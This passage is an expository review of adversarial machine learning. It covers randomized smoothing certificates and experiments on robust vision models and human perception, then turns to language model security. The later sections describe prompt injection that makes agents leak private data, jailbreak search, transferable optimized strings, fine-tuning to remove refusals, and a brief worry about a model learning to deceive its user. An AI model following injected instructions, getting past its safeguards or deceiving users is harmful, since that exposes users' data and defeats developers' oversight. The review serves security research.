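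The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues proved that vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any perturbation beyond it, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the idea from noisy images to noisy training labels, to protect against someone who mislabels part of the training data. Sun and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, whereas an empirical defense has no comparable claim to check.

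Certificates also complete the worst-case test that the 2019 guide recommended. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certification, as *DiffSmooth* (2023) explains, gives a lower bound. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 71% at some radius and an accuracy of 75% under an attack of that size, its true robust accuracy at that radius lies between the two, apart from a small statistical error. Better attacks and better proofs can narrow the gap.

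The floor matters less to an attacker who submits ordinary photographs until one is misclassified. The classifier that Carlini's group used was 88.6% accurate on its own, so this attacker would need about 9 tries on average. Smoothing at the lowest noise level lowered its accuracy to 82.8%, which cuts the average to about 6 tries. The highest noise level, which gives the largest certificates, lowered accuracy to 60.0% and cuts the average to 2.5 tries.

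People who study adversarial examples to learn about generalization get a reliable measurement from smoothing but little explanation, because the theorem, like Ford's formula, holds whatever patterns a network relies on. To find out which patterns a robust network uses, they have to look inside it.

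## What robust models have taught about vision and representation

If adversarial training makes a network ignore patterns that people ignore, its features should be useful for more than resisting attacks, and its judgements should be closer to human ones. Researchers have tested both expectations since 2019, mostly in experiments without an attacker.

### Turning features back into pictures

A network's last-layer features for an image are a list of numbers, called the image's representation. If those numbers describe what the picture shows, two images with nearly the same numbers should look alike. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that with ordinary networks they often don't. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and altered the first until its representation R matched that of the second:

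$$\min_\delta \;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image had almost the same representation as x₂ but still looked like x₁. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered image looked like x₂. The adversarially trained model gave the same result when the search started from random noise, and when x₂ showed a kind of object outside the training classes.

This result is partly expected, since small changes to an image should not move a robust network's representation very far. But the search had to change the image by much more than the ε used in training before the representations matched. The training objective does not specify what such a large change should look like, so the final image's resemblance to the target photograph rather than to noise is informative.

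The researchers also picked single numbers in the representation and altered images to make each number as large as possible. With ordinary networks, this mostly produces meaningless patterns. People usually improve the pictures by adding rules that favour natural-looking images, but then it is hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. The robust network needed no such rules. Increasing the same number produced the same recognizable pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that scored highest on that number also contained the pattern. By stopping the alteration early, the researchers could add stripes to a photograph and leave the rest intact.

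Some researchers have described adversarial training as a way to impose a prior, a preference that developers set before training. Developers choose changes to the input that people ignore, then train the network to ignore them too.

The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims about robust models matching human vision rested mostly on pictures that researchers judged by eye, and that nobody had yet done an in-depth study of robust models with human subjects.

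### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed that the gradients of robust networks follow the edges of objects. Changing a photograph along the gradient to raise an ordinary network's score for a class usually makes the photograph grainy, while doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces an image that resembles the class.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in classifiers that use randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among noisy copies of the input, so the effect is not specific to adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people. The networks became considerably more robust, and more so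 when their gradients were better aligned. Adding the same objective to existing forms of adversarial training improved those too.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients align best with human perception at an intermediate level of robustness, and less well beyond it. The paper attributes this alignment to off-manifold robustness, which means resisting changes that make an image unlike any real photograph while still responding to realistic ones. A network that resists every kind of change would also ignore the differences it needs to tell classes apart.

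Readable gradients help show which changes to an image would alter a network's answer. They do not establish that the network recognizes objects the way people do, because a network can respond to a dog's outline and still distinguish dogs from wolves differently than a person would.

### Less accurate networks that transfer better

In transfer learning, developers train a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller task. They can freeze the network and train only a new linear classifier on its features, or retrain the whole network. More accurate ImageNet networks usually transfer better, so one might expect robust networks, which are less accurate, to transfer worse.

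Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared the two on 12 classification tasks. For each task they chose the best design and, for robust networks, the best ε. They then repeated the measurement with new random seeds, so that a lucky training run would not decide the result. These are the accuracies for six of the tasks and the average for all 12:

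| Task | Ordinary, frozen | Robust, frozen | Ordinary, retrained | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

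With frozen features, the robust networks did at least as well as standard ones on every task. The average gain was 5.2 points, but it drops to 2.7 without the two CIFAR tasks, which account for more than half of the total gain. When the whole network was retrained, which usually gives better results, the average gain was only 0.8 points, and four tasks were practically ties.

The gains are small but surprising, given how much ImageNet accuracy the robust networks had lost. In one comparison of networks with the same design, the ordinary one had 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 96.1% after transfer to CIFAR-10. The robust one had only 56.8% on ImageNet but 97.3% on CIFAR-10. Among networks trained with the same ε, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that the usual trade-off between them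 makes their separate effects hard to see.

The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other tasks. The researchers suspected that the best ε depends on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR images are tiny, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network spreads each original pixel over many new ones, and the differences between classes become large compared with ε. When the researchers shrank the images from all 12 tasks to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the best ε became similar across tasks.

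They also used robust networks as the starting point for programs that locate objects or trace their outlines. The best robust network beat the ordinary one on every task. On one dataset, though, they tried twelve robust networks and only one ordinary one, so the robust networks had more chances to produce the best score.

### Better features or smoother functions

Engstrom and colleagues believed that robust networks learn features closer to those people use. A less ambitious explanation is that adversarial training is regularization, a constraint that discourages overly complicated fits to the training data. It makes the network's output change more gradually as the image changes, and a smoother function may have cleaner gradients and more reusable features without resembling human vision.

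Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Randomized smoothing, which averages over noise, also produces readable gradients. On 10 of the 12 transfer tasks, the best robust networks had trained against very small perturbations, which may have been enough to smooth them without changing much of what they recognize.

Not every constraint on training seems to improve transfer as much as adversarial training does. Salman and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which alters the textures in images so that networks rely less on them. The adversarially trained networks transferred better to every dataset in the comparison. Widening robust networks also kept improving their transfer, while widening ordinary networks stopped helping or made transfer worse. Salman and colleagues called the reason for robust networks' success an open problem.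 Researchers could test whether other smoothing methods work as well by training networks with several of them, matching the networks for ImageNet accuracy, and comparing how well they transfer.

The transfer experiment at least tests the feature account, because it could have failed. If robust features are more general, robust networks should transfer better, but their lower ImageNet accuracy implied that they would transfer worse. The idea about fine detail also roughly predicts where a large ε will do harm. But none of these studies used its explanation to predict the particular images a robust network would get wrong, which would be a harder test.

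### Adversarial images seen for 63 milliseconds

Experiments with people can show more directly whether human and machine vision share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations to fool ten networks at once, because examples that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They also blurred the input to each network roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which is easily visible.

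Thirty-eight people each saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupt further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation was just as strong, but it changed the answers of two test networks in fewer than 1.5% of cases. The upright version fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

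The upright perturbation lowered most viewers' accuracy more than the flipped one did, for example in 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what is apparently the same experiment, with the same design and numbers of viewers, and reports an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 points.

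In another condition, both available labels were wrong. For example, viewers might see a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the label that the perturbation favoured, so it had influenced their choice and not only degraded the image.

With unlimited time, people generally recognized the original objects. In a later test with no time limit, viewers misidentified 13.5% of the cat and dog images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledged that the large perturbations may have hidden useful parts of the image, which could also explain some of the original effect.

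People who see an image only briefly are therefore open to some of the same influences as a network, but the effect on them was much weaker. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why the effect fades with longer viewing. Feedback within the brain, which takes time, may correct the error. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may still be highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, but not to ones built on networks that lack such feedback.

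### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Many were "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network labeled a bagel. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than expected by chance.

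Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the last figure requires very little agreement. Guessing gives an average of one match in 48, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with one. By this measure, 45% of people who couldn't see the images would also count as agreeing. The average person matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

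How often people agreed with the network also depended heavily on which labels they were offered. For an image containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, Dujmović and colleagues offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could explain an orange glow. Over ten images with such competing labels, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random labels, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 labels available. People had apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, a sensible method but far less specific than the network's.

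Even strong agreement would not have shown that people make the same mistakes as classifiers. Zhou and Firestone compared the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which does not mean believing that it is one. A classifier cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one. They also doubted that people could find the gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a faint perturbation. Adversarial examples first seemed puzzling because of faint perturbations like this one.

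### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations, from 2 to 16 colour steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Viewers saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In the most convincing experiment, the picture showed neither of two target classes, and the researchers perturbed one version towards each class. Some viewers had to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Asking about the other class should reverse their choice, so a preference for the sharper or cleaner image could not produce the result.

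In three such experiments, each with almost 400 people, viewers chose the same version as the networks a few percentage points more often than expected by chance. The preference was detectable even with perturbations of 2 colour steps. At that size, people in the omelette experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to create the perturbations.

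This is good evidence that people are slightly sensitive to something in adversarial perturbations, and it weakens the claim that non-robust features are wholly invisible to people. But slightly preferring one picture of an omelette over another is different from misidentifying it. People made few mistakes when asked directly what a perturbed image showed, even at 16 steps, while networks change their answers completely.

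The experiments also hint at which networks are closer to human vision. Viewers clearly preferred perturbations from a self-attention model, which can combine information from distant parts of an image, to those from a convolutional model, which builds up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention model relied somewhat more on shape, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

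### Images that split robust networks

The experiments with people described so far used perturbations and fooling images made mostly with ordinary networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that robust networks see more as people do. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". To keep the results picture-like, they searched only among images that an image generator could produce. Ten people then chose between the two networks' labels for each of the 1,008 images.

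Each of the four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images that involved it, whereas the majority view of other people predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50%, because the two networks compared on each image always disagreed and every human answer matched exactly one of them. But an individual network could have scored much higher, and none did. The researchers' simulations suggest that a network with human-like judgement would have scored about 86%, which would have lowered the others' scores.

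The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in creating the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones.

The researchers did not include ordinary networks in the comparison, so they could not tell whether adversarial training had brought these classifiers closer to people. Earlier work suggests it may have. In 2020, Golan and colleagues used digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers to create images that ordinary and robust networks classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust networks. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which images designed with robust networks controlled activity in the visual cortex of primates more strongly than images designed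 with ordinary ones. A 2025 paper they cite reports that robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can better measure how similar two pictures look.

These results are compatible because robust networks can respond to many of the same shapes as people and still place the boundaries between classes differently. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's behavior only within a small distance of real photographs. Engstrom's group showed that its effects extend much further, but the training does not specify where those boundaries should fall in unfamiliar images.

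### What a security standard would have excluded

Gilmer's group did not object to research like this, provided that nobody presented it as a defense. But if reviewers had accepted only work on plausible attackers, researchers would have had no reason to pursue most of these findings. Recovering an image from a network's features is not a way to break into a system, and the transfer experiments involve no attacker. The robust network with 56.8% accuracy on ImageNet would have looked like a failed product, since its ordinary counterpart was 17 percentage points more accurate. Few people would have thought to try the robust network on another task.

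The scientific work nevertheless depended on the security work. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both began as defenses, and Reznik's group took its 17 additional networks from RobustBench.

The human experiments may have uncovered a new security question. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's groups both wondered whether someone could subtly alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. A bias of two points would hardly affect one viewer but might matter across millions. The experiments have so far covered only objects and animals, so we don't know whether the effect extends to trust.

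## How language models changed the argument

Gilmer and colleagues had asked who would bother to attack an image classifier with faint perturbations. That question is much easier to answer for chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and people look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden.

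Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, had examined more than 100 of them by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reported that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than the computer-optimized kind that has attracted so much research. Jailbreakers, like the phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, mostly rely on simple tricks. Forum posts show that people attack deployed models, but not how many use jailbreaks to do harm.

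Agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account, give attackers another motive, which is to steal private data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. Bullwinkel's team extracted private data this way in several operations.

### An attacker who can type anything

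Having a real adversary did not make the research easier. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued that the field had moved from a toy problem it could not solve to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

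Much of the difficulty comes from losing the limit ε, which was there to keep an image's original label valid. A jailbreak has no original label to preserve, because a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb whatever the user has typed. In symbols, the attacker's problem is roughly

$$\max_{x\in V^*}\;\Pr\big[f(x)\in H\big]$$

where V* is the set of all possible texts, f(x) the model's answer to the text x, and H the set of forbidden answers. The formula contains no starting input and no ε. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, this is the unconstrained attacker, like the thief who can hold anything in front of a stolen phone.

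Attacks on language models are often studied without requiring the attacker's input to stay close to an original. This is more realistic, but researchers no longer have a fixed distance at which to compare defenses. They also have no agreed rule for which successes count. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has technically obtained a forbidden answer but has not revealed a new weakness.

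An attacker who has a copy of the model can also fine-tune it (train it further on new data). This matters for language models because someone who only wants dangerous information doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else. Nobody would count fine-tuning as an attack on an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be worse. Some researchers are trying to build language models that resist fine-tuning. Testing these models means searching over the space of their parameters, which often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input space.

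Treating a forbidden answer as wrong regardless of the input works best for extreme cases. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that a violent scene may be fine from a novelist's assistant but unacceptable from a children's maths tutor. For agents, whether an action is acceptable almost always depends on context. Emailing a sensitive picture may be what the user wants or a serious leak, depending on who receives it. A developer therefore has to specify the forbidden set H for each product before anyone can say whether an attack has succeeded.

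### Who judges the answer

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend), Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. Nobody has such a function, so researchers at first searched the model's answers for particular phrases, and now they mostly use another language model to judge them.

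Rando and colleagues described several problems with using automated judges to score attacks. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also cause the judge to miss a harmful answer. The most awkward case is a defense that uses the same judge as a filter. Suppose the judge misses 20 out of every 100 harmful answers. The defense blocks the other 80, lets those 20 through, and receives a perfect score because the judge misses them again during scoring.

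People are not always better judges than models. Most people can't tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work, and Bullwinkel's team had to consult specialists about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team found that model judges work well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which model judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. Both findings can be true if the judges' accuracy depends heavily on the subject.

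Even a perfect judge would not make scores comparable. Some benchmarks count it as a failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text, though Schwinn and colleagues noted that some developers never trained their models to avoid this. These benchmarks partly measure company policy. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a tester who finds one effective jailbreak and stops reports a 100% failure rate, while a tester who also tries 99 useless ones reports 1% for the same model.

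Researchers also need an equivalent of clean accuracy for language models, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. They can measure a classifier's clean accuracy on a test set, but people use chatbots for too many things for any single test to cover.

### Searching for the worst prompt

As a computer security researcher, Carlini was surprised at how easy image classifiers are to test. A tester can follow the gradient almost straight to a classifier's errors. Nobody can do this with an ordinary compiled program, so people have to look for its bugs one at a time.

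Attackers lose most of this advantage against language models. They can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, so the search has to jump from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages. The goal is also hard to express as a loss, so researchers optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues called the resulting searches close to random, and people still find the strongest attacks by hand.

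A weak attack makes a model look robust, as happened with image defenses. According to Schwinn and colleagues, automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no special defense. The 2019 guide's check that an attacker with no limit should always succeed is also less useful here, because attackers on language models already have no limit and still fail without a lot of manual work. Their failure could mean that the model is robust, the test is faulty, or the attackers need more practice.

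Outsiders exposed most of the weak image defenses by retesting them. Schwinn and colleagues doubted that this would happen for language models, because the models are expensive to run and take a long time to break. Proving that a defense works is not an easy alternative. Randomized smoothing, one method of proof, requires a set of permitted changes and a definition of an error, and a jailbreak test usually has neither.

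Someone at the talk asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, since text has far fewer possible inputs. He agreed that it might, but said he would have no way of knowing. He can check an image defense in two days, and he thinks nobody knows how to do the same for a language model.

He advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that would require solving adversarial examples in full, because "you're going to lose." He was also worried about accidents, such as a model that happens to learn how to deceive its user. His advice rules out promising that a model will never give a certain answer, since that promise covers every possible input. A promise to catch most misuse before it does much damage is easier to keep.

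### Models that change between tests

Many of the most important language models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers may change them without announcing it. In 2023, researchers showed that unreadable strings optimized on open models also worked on commercial ones. Some commercial models soon began to resist these strings, but Schwinn and colleagues noted that outsiders still can't tell whether the developers made the models more robust or added a filter for those particular strings.

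Fixing a known weakness quickly is good for users, but it means that another researcher who repeats the attack a month later may be testing a different system. A comparison between two defenses is also invalid if the model changed between tests.

### Replies to the pessimists

One of the more hopeful views Rando and colleagues considered is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally taken on the real ones. The small-perturbation test was always a simplified substitute. Researchers could have invented a similar test for language models, for instance by letting attackers change only a few words, but they mostly chose not to. This is a fair point about what the field should study, but it does not help anyone measure whether a defense works.

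Others argue that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than image errors, because a classifier must label some images "guacamole" without ever giving that label to a cat, whereas a language model never has to explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues replied that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can ask for it in pieces that look harmless.

Rando and colleagues accepted that newer models are probably harder than older ones to break with typical attacks, but thought that worst-case robustness had barely improved. A rare successful attack also matters more as models become more capable, because the attacker gains more from it.

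The most serious alternative is that developers can add enough other safeguards around an imperfect model to keep failures rare. Rando and colleagues agreed that this protects users, but they objected that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and that other fields of security have suffered serious breaches after keeping researchers out.

### Safeguards around the model

Wang and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI argued that a deployed product has defenses that a bare model lacks. Its developer can check whole conversations instead of single messages, ban users who keep making harmful requests, and block a new jailbreak before it spreads. Wang and colleagues agreed that even the ℓp problem remains unsolved and that it was unrealistic.

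A simple calculation shows how much bans can change. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can keep trying needs 100 attempts on average and will eventually succeed. Now suppose the developer also has a 10% chance of detecting and banning the user after each failed attempt. The chance of success before a ban falls to

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99\times0.90}\approx 9\%$$

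so the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average. The model is exactly as vulnerable as before, but the attack now costs more, especially if new accounts are hard to get. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted more research on detecting people who use several accounts and on verifying users' identities.

Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise described the goal of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth, since developers cannot make a system impossible to break. In early 2025 the team considered most models cheap to jailbreak, which would explain why attackers rarely use expensive methods. The team expected prompt injections to become a contained problem like buffer overflows, memory errors that were a major security problem in the early 2000s. Developers have never eliminated buffer overflows, but layers of precautions now limit most of the damage.

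The argument has limits. Banning users comes too late if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, and it doesn't stop people who run a published model on their own computers. Layered safeguards also help less when they share a weakness. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when both miss the same answers. Wang and colleagues recommended testing safeguards both separately and together.

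Looking at the whole system can also reveal weaknesses outside the model. In one of Microsoft's tests, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes current practice for focusing on flaws in individual models. Researchers can accept both conclusions and still study speculative attacks before criminals use them, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* supports such research if its assumptions are realistic.

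A claim about a whole system has to be precise enough to test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests starting with a safety case, a detailed argument that the safeguards reduce a particular risk to an acceptable level. Red teams then identify the argument's assumptions and look for counterexamples. An assumption such as "we will detect most repeat offenders within ten attempts" could partly serve the purpose that ε served for image classifiers, because an attacker would know what counts as refuting it. But outsiders can check such an assumption only if the developer lets them.

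People who take this view count a safeguard as progress if it makes abuse take more time or money without burdening the developer and ordinary users much. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted in 2018. Showing that a safeguard does this requires measuring attackers' time and money, but Bullwinkel and colleagues called jailbreaks cheap without giving a figure.

### Smaller problems with clear answers

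Schwinn and colleagues wanted some researchers to simplify their problems. Their example is an open model trained to keep a key secret unless the user enters a particular hidden phrase. Researchers would know that a successful input exists, and they could check for the key instead of relying on a judge. A test of whether a model will use explicit slurs would be almost as easy to score.

They also proposed public leaderboards and research versions of commercial models that companies promise not to change for a fixed period. They argued that academics should stop competing to break the newest commercial model. Even open models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, are difficult to make robust.

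Researchers risk solving the small problem and leaving the real one untouched, as they may have done with ℓp norms. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged that people had broken many leading models just by rewording requests, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. They also acknowledged that language models give defenders a new opportunity. A filter can check a chatbot's answer and block it, whereas a classifier outputs only a label. Such filters had done well in early tests.

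An attack might fail the hidden-phrase test because the phrase is as hard to guess as a long password. Such a failure would be poor evidence of how well the attack finds ordinary weaknesses. A good test would need several phrases, some much easier to find than others.

Rando and colleagues reached a compromise similar to Gilmer's. They recognized two good reasons for this research, which are to find security problems in real systems and to understand adversarial machine learning. They asked researchers to say which one they have in mind. Showing that a popular chatbot can produce dangerous material is useful even if nobody can define "dangerous" exactly. Research aimed at understanding should use small, formal problems, because researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope with larger ones.

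Carlini helped write the 2019 guide that defended the small-perturbation test as a minimum requirement for security. For language models, he and his co-authors defended such tests mainly as a way to do science. Scientific progress here means a stronger attack on a fixed model, or a defense that makes the strongest known attacks much harder to carry out.

### Do language models have non-robust features?

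*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) is a partial counterpart to the feature account by Ilyas and colleagues. In it, Duan, Zhao and colleagues asked whether text that looks like nonsense to people can carry meaning for a language model. They shuffled the words of a sentence, added some symbols, and then replaced one token at a time, keeping the changes that made two small models most likely to reconstruct the original sentence. The results look like damaged computer code with a few recognizable words in it.

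They then gave the strings to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English. Some questions were about invented facts, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. These are the average scores:

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
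| Optimized strings | 80% | 54% |

The optimized strings therefore contain something that models with different designs and training data can use. Models can also learn from them. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers in which the instructions had been turned into such strings. On a broad set of questions, the largest model scored 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 63.1% after training on the answers alone.

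The resemblance to the image experiments is weaker than the title suggests. The strings keep some of the original words, and the models' attention was highest on those. When the researchers removed the original words from the search, the results were much worse. The models seem to have picked out familiar words and put them back in order, which people can also do to some extent. The networks in the shifted-label experiment learned to recognize deer from pictures that still looked like cats. A matching result for language would require training a model on text that people read one way and models another, then showing that what it learned holds for ordinary text.

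Duan's experiments also don't explain why jailbreaks work. Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. Rando and colleagues cited a 2024 paper in which Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal values controls whether the model refuses a request. Developers can try to use such directions to detect and stop unwanted behaviour, whatever the prompt looks like. Rando and colleagues were sceptical because later attacks had defeated adversarial-image detectors that relied on similar signals. They added that other researchers had already shown that the language-model methods don't reliably prevent unwanted behaviour.

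Finding the refusal direction helps researchers understand the failure, even if it makes a poor defense. It shows how a model represents the decision to refuse, but not why training left so many requests that don't trigger a refusal. Researchers could test whether superposition, which can make small networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, is a cause. An explanation would be convincing if researchers could use it to predict from a model's internal values, before trying any jailbreaks, which kinds of new request the model would fail to refuse.
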